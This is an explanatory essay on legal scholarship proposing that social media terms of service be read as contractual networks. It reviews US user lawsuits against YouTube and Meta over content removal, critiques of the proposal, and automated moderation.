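# Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel's proposal to read social media terms as a network of contracts

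## Why users lose contract claims over removed posts and accounts

Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook moderate content by removing posts, limiting who sees them and suspending the accounts of people who break their rules. They do this under a standard contract that each user accepts on joining, and in the United States that contract has shielded them almost completely when users sue. In *Social Media as Contractual Networks* (2022), Niva Elkin-Koren, Giovanni De Gregorio and Maayan Perel say they think contract law could limit a platform's discretion if courts changed how they read the contract.

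The article appeared in the *Iowa Law Review* in 2022 (volume 107, issue 3, pages 987–1049). A first version was posted on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on February 10, 2021. At about that time, Elkin-Koren was a law professor at Tel Aviv University, De Gregorio a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford and Perel an assistant professor at Netanya Academic College in Israel. Platforms were then under heavy pressure to act against disinformation about Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, and most of the debate concerned free speech. In a short summary also titled *Social Media as Contractual Networks*, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2021) point to the more private loss of a small business or independent creator whose account disappears, along with the followers, income and reputation that took years to build.

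### What the user agreed to

Terms of service are the standard contract between a platform and its users, who can accept or decline it but not negotiate. Community guidelines are the platform's rules on what people may post, and users don't normally sign them separately. The federal trial court for the Northern District of California noted in a 2023 ruling that YouTube's terms incorporate its guidelines. Anyone who accepts the terms in order to upload a video has therefore accepted the guidelines too.

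A user who breaks a guideline therefore breaks the contract. In *A contract law approach to private censorship of art*, Melian Pérez and El-Mecky (2024) argue that Meta should likewise be liable when it removes content its rules allow. Its nudity rules expressly allow photographs of paintings and sculptures of nude figures, so an artist whose photograph of such a work is removed ought to have an ordinary claim for breach of contract. They concede that US courts have not accepted this argument, and cite *Doe v. Google* (2020), in which people sued without success after YouTube removed their political channels shortly before the presidential election.

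Elkin-Koren and colleagues attribute users' losses to an assumption that courts make before they consider any particular clause. Courts treat the agreement as "dyadic", a contract that concerns only the platform and the user who is suing. This leaves out the other users, although their posts, comments and attention are what the platform sells to advertisers and what attracts more users. Elkin-Koren and colleagues want courts to see a contractual network instead, meaning a set of linked contracts among independent parties who depend on one another and pursue a common goal.

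### From complaint to dismissal

Most of these suits end before anyone has gathered evidence. The platform asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge assumes the user's account of the facts is true and decides whether it would support a legal claim. For breach of contract in California, a user needs a contract, performance of the user's own obligations, a breach by the platform and resulting damage. If the platform can point to a clause that allowed its action, there is no breach, and the judge need not consider whether the platform had good reasons or what the user lost.

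Erik Mishiyev, one of two plaintiffs Elkin-Koren and Perel name, lost this way in *Mishiyev v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (Northern District of California, 2020). He had uploaded original music, DJ mixes and celebrity interviews to two YouTube channels since 2007. He said that the channels had over 250,000 subscribers and that his share of the advertising revenue, his main source of income, was more than $300,000 between 2012 and 2018. In 2019 YouTube closed his account and removed all his videos, citing repeated copyright violations. Mishiyev said YouTube was really retaliating against him for threatening to sue.

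Judge William Alsup began with YouTube's terms. Section 6.G let YouTube remove material once someone notified it of a copyright infringement, and section 7 let it close the accounts of repeat infringers. A user could dispute an infringement claim by filing a counter-notice, but section 8.B left the decision to restore the video to YouTube's "sole discretion". Mishiyev's main contract claim was that YouTube had wrongly refused to restore his videos. Alsup applied the California Supreme Court's rule in *Carma* (1992) that a defendant does not breach a contract by doing what its express terms permit. He reasoned that even if YouTube had retaliated as alleged, it still had an express right to close a repeat infringer's account.

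Mishiyev also argued that YouTube had to use its discretion in good faith. US contract law implies a covenant of good faith, a duty not to deprive the other party of the benefit of the bargain, and a user facing a "sole discretion" clause would naturally invoke it. Alsup rejected the argument, relying on *Storek* (2002), the case Mishiyev had cited in support. Courts cannot use the covenant to forbid what the contract expressly permits. The defendant in *Storek* only had to make an "objectively reasonable" determination, and Mishiyev had never disputed YouTube's finding that he lacked the rights to material in his videos. Alsup dismissed the contract claim for good, without leave to amend it. He mentioned the subscribers and the $300,000 in his summary of the facts but did not rely on them in his reasoning on the contract.

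As evidence for the authors' thesis the case is mixed. A user who does not deny posting other people's music is hardly the clearest victim of arbitrary moderation, and a judge who considered the interests of everyone on YouTube might well have let the termination stand. More helpful to the authors is how little Alsup needed in order to decide. Once the infringement finding stood, YouTube's motive was legally irrelevant, and so was the size of the loss. (Mishiyev later sued YouTube again, over further takedowns and alleged shadow-banning, the practice of quietly showing a user's posts to fewer people. Goldman (2020), in *YouTuber Loses Lawsuit Over Channel Termination*, reports in an update that Alsup, ruling in April 2025, called the new suit "déjà vu".)

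YouTube has since reworded its terms. A clause that the District of Connecticut (2024) quoted in a March ruling lets YouTube remove content that breaches the agreement or "may cause harm to YouTube, our users, or third parties". This wording is narrower than sole discretion because it names grounds, but it has not obviously helped users. In May the Ninth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Mercola, a health publisher whose account YouTube had terminated. Mercola relied on a clause about how YouTube may modify the agreement. The judges thought his interpretation would severely undermine the provisions that let YouTube immediately close an account that it believes violates the guidelines. They added that it would conflict with a public policy of allowing seriously harmful content to be removed immediately.

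### The two Lewis cases

The other plaintiff whom Elkin-Koren and Perel name is "Lewis", with no citation, and two people called Lewis have sued over YouTube's decisions. Bob Lewis, who ran a channel called "Misandry Today", sued over videos that YouTube had removed, restricted or stripped of advertising, in the Northern District of California case *Lewis v. Google LLC* (2020). His claims, which Goldman (2020) lists in *Section 230 Ends Demonetized YouTuber's Lawsuit*, included a good-faith claim, but much of the rest concerned free speech, discrimination, false advertising and fraud. Jan Lewis sued only for breach of contract, over a suspended account. Elkin-Koren and Perel probably mean her case, since they present it as a contract dispute alongside Mishiyev's. However, they also speak of lost livelihoods, and she had never earned anything from her videos.

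Jan Lewis opened her YouTube channel in 2006 and posted 24 videos of her musical group, the Remington Riders, which drew nearly 500,000 views. In November 2012 she found the channel gone. According to the complaint in *Lewis v. YouTube, LLC*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 2015, YouTube answered her inquiries by sending the text of section 4.H of its terms. That section bans several unrelated things, including automated access to the site, harvesting personal information and commercial solicitation, and YouTube did not tell her which of these she was accused of. She received the same text when she wrote back to deny any violation, and again when she filed an appeal. YouTube later claimed that she had been soliciting other users for commercial purposes. It eventually restored the account, but without the old videos, comments or view counts.

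Her legal theory was close to the one that Elkin-Koren and colleagues published years later. She argued that her videos and her activity among other users had helped generate the traffic that YouTube sold to advertisers, and that in return she could reasonably expect YouTube to keep her channel up as long as she followed the rules. Without deciding whether she was right, the judges assumed that YouTube had breached the terms and ruled against her on remedy. She could not recover damages because a limitation-of-liability clause excluded compensation for "errors or omissions in any content", and the judges held that deleting her videos was an omission. They considered such clauses appropriate for services offered to the public for free. She also could not get an order restoring the channel as it had been, because nothing in the terms obliged YouTube to keep particular videos or to display view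 counts and comments.

In their summary, Elkin-Koren and Perel write that courts focus on the explicit terms, which usually give platforms unlimited discretion, and dismiss users' claims. That describes *Mishiyev* well, but in *Lewis v. YouTube* the discretion clause played no part in the decision. A better theory of breach, including a network theory, would not have helped Lewis unless it also dealt with the liability clause.

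### A good-faith claim that got further

*Darnaa v. Google*, a federal suit from 2015, arose from the same section of YouTube's terms. YouTube had moved "Cowgirl", a music video by the artist Darnaa, to a new address and reset its view count, saying that someone had used automated tools to inflate the number. Darnaa's company sued for breach of the covenant of good faith. Pietz and Hammond (2016) explain in *YouTube Rulings Emphasize the Importance of an OSP's Terms of Service* that the court found it unclear whether the terms allowed YouTube to remove videos and their view counts whenever it decided that a user had broken the rules. Because the terms gave YouTube no clear express right to do this, the good-faith claim was sufficient. The court dismissed it in December 2015 only because the company had filed too late, and allowed the company to try again if it could justify the delay.

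The same order, *Darnaa, LLC v. Google, Inc. et al*, shows that terms are not void merely because one side drafted them and the other had to take or leave them. Nobody disputed that the terms were a contract of this kind, called a contract of adhesion. In California, that establishes some degree of procedural unconscionability, or unfairness in how the contract was made, and leads a court to scrutinize the substance of the terms more closely. The judge was not persuaded that these terms were unconscionable.

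The decision in *Lewis v. YouTube* came later that month, and YouTube promptly asked the federal court to reconsider in light of it. In 2017 Darnaa lost on the same clause as Jan Lewis had. Soocher (2017), in *California Federal Court Rules in Favor of YouTube*, reports that Judge Alsup, by then in charge of the case, upheld the liability clause as it applied to an "interruption or cessation of transmission" and dismissed the suit. Darnaa had invoked a California statute against contract terms that excuse a party's own fraud or willful injury, but this did not save the claim before Alsup or on appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled in November 2018. The 2015 ruling therefore gives users some support, but not much. It depended on a gap in YouTube's drafting, which a platform can close when it next revises its terms, and it yielded no remedy.

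Goldman and Miers (2021), in *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals*, collected 62 US cases, up to March 2021, in which users had sued internet services over removed content or terminated accounts. The services won essentially all of them, usually early. Miers had become a policy analyst at Google by the time the study came out. Goldman and Miers warn that the collection is incomplete, because legal databases miss many rulings, and that it can't support statistically reliable conclusions, but the results are so one-sided that the pattern is still clear. The failed claims included contract and consumer claims as well as allegations of censorship and discrimination, often in the same complaint.

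### Why other law leaves the gap open

Users cannot easily turn to the Constitution, because the First Amendment restrains the government and a platform is a private company. Goldman's *YouTube (Again) Defeats Lawsuit Over Content Removal* reports that Bob Lewis tried, and the Ninth Circuit held that YouTube is not a state actor. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky collect similar rulings. A private company counts as a state actor under the "public function" test only if it does something that traditionally only the state has done, and courts do not think that hosting speech qualifies. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky contrast this with Germany, where in July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held part of Facebook's terms invalid after weighing the company's freedom to do business against its users' freedom of expression. The court expected Facebook to tell users about a removal, give the reason and let them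 respond. American judges have no comparable doctrine for applying constitutional rights between private parties.

Legislation faces a First Amendment problem, because a law that forces a platform to carry posts interferes with the platform's own editorial choices. Elkin-Koren and colleagues mention these constitutional limits on what they call top-down intervention, and they also doubt that governments are neutral. Goanta (2023), in *The New Social Media*, a published response to the article, quotes their remark that governments have a "vested interest" in using platforms to govern online speech. Someone who worries about a platform's power over speech may not want to give more of that power to a regulator with such an interest. Elkin-Koren and colleagues also do not expect competition to solve the problem while a handful of companies dominate online conversation.

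Mills (2024), in *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance*, takes a similar view of public law, blaming political deadlock and the platforms' commercial preferences as well as the Constitution. Mills also agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that scholars have neglected contract law. Goldman and Miers oppose laws that would compel platforms to carry all lawful posts, partly because such laws would impose one standard on every service. Elkin-Koren and colleagues also favor variety and hope that private lawsuits would let different models of moderation develop, but Goldman and Miers see variety as a reason to leave platforms' discretion alone.

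Mishiyev also sued in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Alsup rejected his negligence claim because in California a breach of contract becomes a tort only if it also violates a duty independent of the contract, and Mishiyev could name no such duty. Mishiyev's second claim was that YouTube had interfered with his relationships with his subscribers. This claim required a contract or a specific economic relationship with a third party, and Alsup found neither. The money Mishiyev said he earned from subscribers had come from YouTube under their agreement, and the bookings and sponsorships he might have won were speculative. This reasoning is hard to fault if the terms are read as a contract between two parties, but it gave the quarter of a million subscribers who made the channel valuable no legal place in the dispute.

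## How a court would apply the network reading

European scholars of private law developed the theory that could give those subscribers legal recognition. They developed it for networks of businesses, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues ask courts to apply it to a social media platform's terms of service.

### Teubner, Cafaggi and the franchise

Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar, was interested in businesses that remain separate companies but work together too closely for their deals to count as independent. Franchising is his best illustration. A restaurant owner who joins a hamburger chain signs a contract with the franchisor and usually none with the other owners. But a dirty kitchen in one restaurant drives customers away from the others, and every owner pays for a brand whose value depends on what the rest do. A court that reads each franchise agreement alone has no obvious way to take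 this dependence into account.

In *Networks as Connected Contracts* (2011), Teubner gives three features of a network of contracts, which Melian Pérez and El-Mecky set out in their article on the censorship of art. The two-party contracts refer to one another, expressly or through the way the parties carry them out. They relate in substance to a common project, which Teubner calls the "network purpose". The members cooperate closely, with legal effect, and so form an economic unit. Teubner thinks each member acts in its own interest but also, implicitly, as an agent for the others.

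Fabrizio Cafaggi, an Italian scholar of contract law, also published a definition in 2011, under which a contractual network needs a strong collective interest, a common objective that the members pursue, and a high level of interdependence among the contracts and the activities carried out under them. Goanta notes that Elkin-Koren and colleagues use this definition. It probably suits social media better than Teubner's because it doesn't require the contracts to refer to one another, and one user's agreement with YouTube never refers to another user's. But without such cross-references, more depends on whether the members actually share an objective.

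### Users as customers and suppliers

Social media users are usually seen as customers who give the platform their attention and personal data instead of money. Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel accept this view of what they call the vertical relationship, between the platform and each user, but add a horizontal relationship among users. Users also supply the content, which shapes what other users expect when they open the app. For example, someone who follows a channel for its weekly music mixes has come for work made by the musician, not the platform.

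Melian Pérez and El-Mecky apply Teubner's idea to platforms and users in two steps. They regard the first as evident: platforms and users remain independent, since opening an account does not create a new company. They think courts are overlooking the second, which is that platforms' and users' transactions depend on one another because the platform makes its money from the interaction between users.

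Elkin-Koren and Perel argue that a platform's business interests can shift over time, away from what users expect and from the goals in the contract, so users might need a court even if the platform depends on them. A site that built its audience on amateur musicians may later earn more from television clips, and by then the musicians have spent years building a following there that they can't take elsewhere.

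### From members to remedy

Elkin-Koren and Perel want courts to ask whether a removal or suspension meets the contractual expectations of the network's members and advances their common goals as a network. To answer that, a judge would have to settle several issues, presumably in the following order.

The judge would first identify the network's members and what they expect of one another. According to Goanta's summary of the Iowa article, the network connects platforms, users and "cultural entrepreneurs", roughly the people who make a business of what they post. Whether advertisers are also members is harder to decide. If they are, the judge must also respect their wish to keep their brands away from controversial posts, and will uphold many more removals. Elkin-Koren and Perel seem to lean toward excluding advertisers, since they want moderation to follow "the shared interests of the community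 of users". Goanta doubts that anyone outside the platform could draw up the list of members. Under the network reading, the judge would also consider what Mishiyev's subscribers expected of his channel.

The judge would next have to identify the common goal. Elkin-Koren and Perel write of goals "agreed upon in the contract", which suggests that the judge should look in the terms and guidelines. They also argue that the terms alone do not reflect the real relationship, because the members' mutual expectations create further rights and duties. A judge would therefore also have to look at how people use the platform. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky rely more on the documents. They take the goal of Facebook and Instagram from the terms and summarize it as connected communities that can share expressions and opinions on a global scale.

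A court would have to decide how broadly to define the network's goal. Instagram's guidelines, as Melian Pérez and El-Mecky quote them, describe "an authentic and safe place for inspiration and expression". A user whose post was removed will stress expression, while the platform's lawyers will stress safety. The judge could avoid this dispute by taking a narrower goal from the detailed rules on, say, nudity or satire. That would be easier to apply, but it comes close to enforcing the guidelines as written, which doesn't require a theory of networks.

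The judge then compares the removal with the goal, and the result can depend on how the test is worded. Elkin-Koren and Perel ask in their summary whether the removal *advances* the goal. In a passage of the Iowa article that Melian Pérez and El-Mecky quote, users could claim that the platform's actions "compromise the shared goal of the network". Many removals do neither. If a platform deletes one holiday photo from an account with thousands, the community is no better off and hardly worse off. The platform would lose that case if the removal had to advance the goal, but win if it only had to avoid compromising it. The second test seems more realistic, since it would be odd for a court to make a platform justify every deletion by its benefit to everyone else.

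Melian Pérez and El-Mecky add that the platform's commercial interests must not override the goal. They imagine a platform that removes content it had committed to allowing, because the removal increases engagement among some users. The network reading could make that motive decisive, whereas the two-party reading that Judge Alsup used in *Mishiyev* made motive irrelevant once the terms permitted the action. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky make an exception for users who have broken the community's basic rules, so the network reading would not protect someone who posts other people's music.

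If the removal compromises the goal, the platform has broken its contract with the user, because each two-party contract may contain an obligation requiring both sides to uphold the goal that all the members share. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky say that members of the network could then claim damages. Read literally, this would let a subscriber sue over the loss of somebody else's channel, though it's hard to see how a court would value that loss. A judge would also have to choose between awarding money and ordering the platform to restore the post, and would still have to deal with the kind of liability clause that defeated Jan Lewis's claim.

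According to Melian Pérez and El-Mecky, a platform in a contractual network also must not change its terms arbitrarily, and it must give users adequate notice before it changes them. The platform writes the documents in which the court looks for the common goal, so without some limit it could rewrite that goal as soon as a user relied on it. The notice duty covers only changes to the rules and would not oblige a platform to warn a user before taking down a post. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Mercola, an American court would probably be reluctant to require such a warning.

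### A photograph of a nude painting

Suppose an artist posts a photograph of her own oil painting of a nude woman on Instagram, and Instagram removes it, although Meta's rules allow such pictures. The version of the policy that Melian Pérez and El-Mecky consulted in August 2023 also allowed nudity in protests, breastfeeding and pictures of mastectomy scars.

Such mistakes are not rare. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky cite a 2019 study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins of how Instagram moderated images of women's bodies. Up to 22 percent of the images were potential false positives, which Instagram had removed although they did not appear to violate its policies. In 2017 Facebook rejected a Christmas card with a picture of a robin as an "adult item". Some artists now add shadows over genitals or breasts, or change their style altogether, to avoid losing their posts.

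Under the two-party reading, the artist would argue that the policy is part of the contract and that she followed it. Meta's lawyers would reply that a rule allowing a type of image isn't a promise to keep every example of it online, and point to whatever discretion the terms give the company. A judge who accepted this would dismiss the claim under the *Carma* rule, as Alsup did in *Mishiyev*. The judge would not consider how much the painting mattered to the artist's followers or to her sales.

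Melian Pérez and El-Mecky think she ought to win even so, because users can reasonably expect a company to keep to rules it drafted. European law gives their view some support. A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services requires a service to have the qualities that a consumer may reasonably expect, and the provider's public statements help determine those qualities. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky acknowledge that two commentators on the directive, Schulze and Staudenmayer, find this standard too abstract to settle whether a service conforms to the contract.

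Under the network reading, the judge would treat the artist, her followers and Instagram's other users as members of the network, and expression as at least part of their common goal. The nudity policy would be evidence of what members could expect to post and see. The artist broke no rule, and removing the picture deprived her followers of something they could expect to find there under the policy. The judge could find a breach unless Meta had a reason connected with the community's own interests. This analysis follows from the test that Melian Pérez and El-Mecky describe, although none of the sources contains every step of it.

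Meta could still reasonably answer that one mistaken deletion among billions of posts hardly compromises the goal of the whole network. To rebut this, the artist would need to show a pattern. A figure like the 22 percent could be important evidence, although it is an upper estimate for one kind of image. In a two-party claim, a single broken promise is enough. So the network reading would help the artist get past the discretion clause but might leave her with more to prove.

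The example is also close to the best case for a user, because Meta's own policy supported the artist's case. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky concede that their argument would be weak against a platform that rejects all nudity. Such a platform could remove the same photograph without disappointing anyone's contractual expectations, and a cautious company might decide it is safer to promise less.

### People outside the contract

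A museum visitor who has never used Instagram may still have an interest in what artists feel free to paint. The network reading does not help such a person, because it widens the group whose interests count to all the platform's members but no further. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky therefore also argue that courts should depart from what they call the "party primacy norm" when a contract harms outsiders. This norm is the principle that courts should interpret a contract to carry out the parties' wishes.

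Melian Pérez and El-Mecky rely on Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2022), who point to insurance law and contracts that cause environmental damage as areas where courts already interpret agreements in favor of people who never signed them. They also cite a rule from the Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often consult. Under this rule, courts favor the interpretation that benefits the public when a public interest is at stake. Ben-Shahar and colleagues suggest that if a provider warrants that its service has some social or ethical quality, and the warranty turns out to be untrue, the provider should have to compensate the wider social interest as well as the buyer. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky think that some social networks make such warranties when they promise to promote free expression.

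This extension could easily help the platforms instead. Ben-Shahar and colleagues also describe cases in which the danger to society rose sharply after the parties had signed. Courts sometimes reinterpreted those contracts so that a party who breached the contract to reduce the harm did not have to bear the cost. A platform that removed false medical claims during a pandemic could say it had done the same. If judges may look beyond the parties, they will find members of the public who want a post to stay up and others whom it might hurt. The Ninth Circuit has already shown in *Mercola* that it finds the interest in preventing harm more pressing.

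### Many lawsuits instead of one regulator

Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel present their proposal as a "bottom-up" check through private ordering, in which users would hold platforms to account with contract claims, without waiting for a legislature. The term often has a different meaning. Jennejohn (2022), in *Do Networks Govern Contracts?*, uses it for the social norms and damage to reputation that keep business partners honest without much help from courts. The network proposal depends on courts, because a user who has lost an account has few informal ways to punish a company the size of Meta.

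The check on platforms is supposed to work through the threat of further claims. If users could win cases over what Elkin-Koren and Perel call "capricious, biased, or unfair removal decisions", each such decision would carry a risk for the platform, which would then have more reason to bring its rules into line with what users want. The pressure would come from many users bringing different grievances before different judges, rather than from a single authority deciding what the rules should be. Since millions of people accept the same terms, one successful claim could matter to far more users than the one who brought it.

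Different platforms could also keep different rules, because the judge measures a removal against the goal of that network. A court could correctly allow a site for job-seekers to take down the nude painting as out of place and forbid a site for artists to do the same. Lawsuits could in this way produce the variety that Elkin-Koren and Perel hope for, which they expect to make public debate more pluralist. This flexibility also creates uncertainty, since two judges might well find different goals in the same terms, and a platform can't follow both.

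### Removals by software

Much of a platform's moderation is automated. Elkin-Koren and Perel do not mention automated moderation in their summary of the network proposal, but they would have courts ask how a removal affects the members and their goal. That question presumably applies in the same way whether a person or a program removed the post.

Elkin-Koren and Perel had written about automated copyright enforcement as early as 2016. In *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), published a year after the Iowa article, they argue that when software enforces speech rules, people lose occasions to debate what the rules should be. Their example is Manny Marotta, a history graduate who reported the events of a century earlier on social media as if they were news. On July 29, 2021, he posted on Instagram that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party, with a black-and-white photograph.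 Instagram removed the post automatically and rejected his appeal, saying the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations".

Elkin-Koren and Perel suspect that Hitler's name or face triggered the filter, but their objection doesn't depend on whether Instagram made a mistake. In court, Marotta could have argued that the post had educational value, and the other side that it might mislead or incite people. Another court might have weighed these arguments differently. Anyone who disliked the result could have criticized the reasoning in public or pressed elected representatives to change the law. A machine-learning filter applies definitions and probabilities fixed in advance, and has a single trade-off between free speech and competing values built in. Outsiders can't effectively dispute that trade-off because they can't see it.

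This account strengthens the case for letting users sue. A lawsuit over Marotta's post would have forced Instagram to give reasons, and under the network reading those reasons would have had to refer to other users' interests. But Elkin-Koren and Perel also write that simply applying traditional legal procedures to AI moderation would be futile, given its scope and scale. That is in tension with a proposal that depends on lawsuits. The two positions are compatible if lawsuits are used to change a platform's general policies and something else handles the many individual removals made each day.

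For that second job, Elkin-Koren and Perel propose building disagreement into the software. They suggest "contesting algorithms", modeled on the way opposing parties argue a case in court, and separating the functions within a moderation system, much as a constitution separates the powers of government. Neither suggestion relies on contract law, and a platform would have to adopt them voluntarily or under pressure from the legal policy they recommend.

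## Whether platform users form a network with a common goal

A judge could apply the network reading only after finding that a platform's users form a network. In a response published in the online edition of the *Iowa Law Review* in May 2023, Catalina Goanta, an associate professor of private law and technology at Utrecht University, doubts that they do. She shares Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel's worry about platforms' discretion and accepts that platforms, creators and users depend on one another. But Cafaggi's definition also requires a common objective and a collective interest, and Goanta finds neither.

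Other scholars have been more willing to use the idea. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky adopted it for censored artists without discussing Goanta's objections, and Gilad Mills borrowed part of it for a rival theory. The readership of Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel's article seems modest so far. Scopus, a database of academic literature, listed 12 citations of it by June 2026.

### Social media as a shop

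Legal scholars often treat social media as a public square. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, described online speech in 2018 as a triangle of states, platforms and speakers. Goanta thinks buying and selling have since become central to what people do on these sites, and she calls the result a shop. Platforms that once made money mainly from targeted advertising now also profit from "content monetization", her term for the various ways creators earn money from their posts, and from "social commerce", or selling within online communities.

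Her examples come largely from a *Forbes* list of top creators. Jimmy Donaldson, known on YouTube as MrBeast, earned $54 million in 2021 and has started a burger business. Elliot Tebele, who runs a popular Instagram meme account, earned $30 million and also sells card games and tequila. In 2020 Mike Bloomberg's presidential campaign hired Tebele's agency to make memes. YouTube has teamed up with Shopify, an e-commerce company, so that viewers can buy products mentioned in a video.

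This selling requires many contracts besides the one between a platform and a user. The Iowa article covers platforms, creators and users, and Goanta adds seven more groups. Data analytics companies and individual web developers connect to the platform through its API, an interface for outside software. Businesses buy advertising from the platform or from influencers, often through public relations agencies. Payment companies process subscriptions and small purchases, logistics companies fulfill the orders, and e-commerce firms have a stake in whether viewers buy. News, media and telecom companies rely on the platform to deliver their content. She does not consider the list complete.

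The links between these groups also change. In 2022 TikTok launched "Branded Missions", which let advertisers invite creators to make videos and then turn the most successful ones into ads. Brands and influencers had previously made such deals off the platform. Nobody new joined the network, but TikTok became an intermediary in these deals. Goanta concludes that only the platforms know how these networks are really structured, so nobody else can judge what interests the members have.

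This is a serious objection if a judge needs to identify every member of the network, but that seems doubtful. A bakery that supplies a hamburger chain has a contract with someone in the chain and benefits when the chain does well, yet few people would ask whether a dispute between the franchisor and a restaurant owner served the bakery's interests. Under Cafaggi's definition, the members of a network pursue an objective together, so a judge could reasonably leave out a company that only processes payments or ships parcels.

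This is somewhat circular, because the judge needs to know the goal to decide who belongs to the network, but has to find that goal by looking at the members. The judge could avoid this by starting with everyone who accepted the same terms of service. The platform can't hide that group, and it includes creators as well as ordinary users. It would leave out many large advertisers but include small businesses that advertise from their owners' accounts.

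Goanta's picture creates another difficulty, which she does not pursue. If people come to a shop to trade, the goal they most plausibly share is trade, and removing a post that frightens advertisers may well advance it. The network reading would then favor the platform. Goanta, Straub and van de Kerkhof (2024) take a less firm view in their foreword to *Radical Reforms*, a collection of essays on social media contracts, writing that platforms may not be "mere marketplaces" either, because what happens on them affects the public interest.

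### Guidelines and mandatory law

Goanta rejects the idea that a platform's content rules could show what the network's members have in common even if nobody can list those members. One reason is that the legal status of community guidelines is uncertain. She writes that platforms rarely state clearly that the guidelines are part of the binding contract. The guidelines might instead be a code of conduct that only the platform interprets. She also recognizes that platforms often close the accounts of people who break the guidelines, which makes it awkward to call them non-binding.

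There is probably less doubt about the largest platforms than she suggests. A federal court has already read YouTube's guidelines as part of its terms, and Melian Pérez and El-Mecky point to provisions in Facebook's terms that make a breach of its policies a breach of contract. It remains uncertain whether the guidelines also bind the platform.

Goanta also argues that mandatory law, which the parties cannot contract out of, often overrides the guidelines. Her main example is advertising. Most platforms let users report scams but not misleading or undisclosed advertising, even though some countries regulate such advertising strictly. In 2021 Norway passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose when they have retouched a picture. Rules like this protect consumers better than the guidelines do, so a consumer would be worse off relying on the contract than on the law.

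She is right about advertising, but her example concerns posts that a platform leaves up. Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel are concerned with posts that it takes down and accounts that it closes, often when the law requires neither. No statute required Instagram to delete a photograph of a nude painting. A judge couldn't enforce a common goal that involved breaking advertising law, but the same limit applies to every contract. The objection is stronger across borders. If mandatory rules differ between Norway and the United States, users who accepted identical terms may still have different legitimate expectations, which makes a single worldwide goal harder to defend.

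### Different beliefs, shared purpose

Goanta's other argument about moderation is that users' moral views and tastes vary enormously, and the algorithms that select posts can exaggerate the differences. She cites field studies on Twitter by Brady and colleagues, who asked people how outraged they had felt when posting political tweets and asked observers how outraged the posters seemed. The observers perceived more outrage than the posters reported. Goanta thinks a common objective could exist at best within a small community, such as the followers of one creator. Even that might not help, because harms that affect such a community as a whole are rare, and people who join a collective lawsuit often come from different communities.

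However, members of a network do not need identical interests. The restaurant owners in Teubner's franchise may compete for the same customers, and each would presumably like to pay the franchisor less, but they all suffer if one kitchen is dirty. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky likewise assume that each member keeps its own interests while a shared objective connects the contracts. The Twitter studies arguably weaken Goanta's case, since they suggest that people are less angry with one another than they appear. They also show that a judge could easily misjudge users' expectations by inferring them from their posts.

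The point about collective lawsuits doesn't fully address the proposal either, because under the network reading one user can sue alone, and the judge can draw on the other members' expectations to interpret that user's contract. The followers don't need to have suffered a loss large enough to sue over.

Still, Cafaggi's definition calls for a *strong* collective interest, and platform users disagree about politics, religion and nudity. They probably do share an interest in having the platform apply its published rules evenly and tell people what they did wrong. Mills similarly writes that keeping a platform safe enough for people to take part serves both the platform and its users, at least as a collective.

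This is a minimal purpose, but it could decide some cases. Jan Lewis could have used it to argue her case, because YouTube never told her which part of section 4.H she had broken. But it would not help a judge decide whether a platform should allow disputed medical claims, since some members want to read them and others want them removed. The network reading therefore looks more convincing against arbitrary enforcement than against a rule that some users dislike. Elkin-Koren and Perel hope for more, since they want users to influence the policies themselves.

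A judge might do better to look for the purpose behind one specific rule. In the version of Meta's nudity policy that Melian Pérez and El-Mecky quote, Meta explains that people share nude pictures to protest, to raise awareness of a cause, or for educational or medical reasons, and that it makes allowances where the intent is clear. A judge could infer that the policy aims to permit nudity with a serious, non-sexual point, and could apply that purpose to a kind of picture the policy doesn't list. This purpose gives a user more than the literal rule does, and it is far more definite than "expression".

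It is probably the most workable version of the common goal, but Meta wrote the policy alone and may have drawn the line with advertisers in mind. A reason behind one party's rule becomes a shared goal only if the other members also rely on it. An artist might show this with evidence that painters built their followings on Instagram because it allowed such pictures. The rule also has to be clear enough to reveal a purpose. Melian Pérez and El-Mecky note that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts showing transgender and non-binary people with bare chests. The Board recommended clearer criteria for the policy.

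### Users who run a business

In *Digital Platforms' Business Users* (2022), Ohad Somech, Perel and Elkin-Koren object that private law often treats a platform's users as a homogeneous group. People who sell through a platform depend on it more heavily than other users do, because it controls their customer data and they have invested in a presence there that they cannot easily move. Somech and colleagues propose treating sellers' agreements with platforms as a new type of contract, neither a consumer contract nor an ordinary commercial one.

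They return to the subject in an essay in *Radical Reforms*. Buffie Purselle, an influencer and former reality television star, lost access to an Instagram account with over 130,000 followers. Elkin-Koren, Somech and Perel describe how a competitor can break into a small firm's account and post illegal material so that the platform's software blocks the account. Consumer law typically lets the owner cancel the contract and claim limited damages, which is little use to someone who wants the account back. Under commercial law, business people are expected to have negotiated for the risks they face, but a small firm can't negotiate with Meta.

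Meta's terms let a "consumer" sue at home under local law but send other disputes to California. Israeli courts have already moved away from this division. In *Troym Miller v. Facebook Ireland* (2022), a company that ran fashion fairs accused Facebook of negligently combining its separate business accounts. The Israeli Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case, holding that the meaning of "consumer" depends on gaps in information and bargaining power. Small and medium-sized businesses can qualify, but large, sophisticated ones cannot. In an earlier district court case, *Necht v. Facebook* (2020), the plaintiff promoted online courses through pages linked to a personal profile. The court thought Facebook had mixed personal and business use by design.

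Elkin-Koren, Somech and Perel conclude that courts should place these contracts on a spectrum between consumer and business agreements. They discuss three rulings on Meta's definition that are encouraging for small firms, but the rulings concern where a case is heard and under which law, and do not establish that closing an account was a breach.

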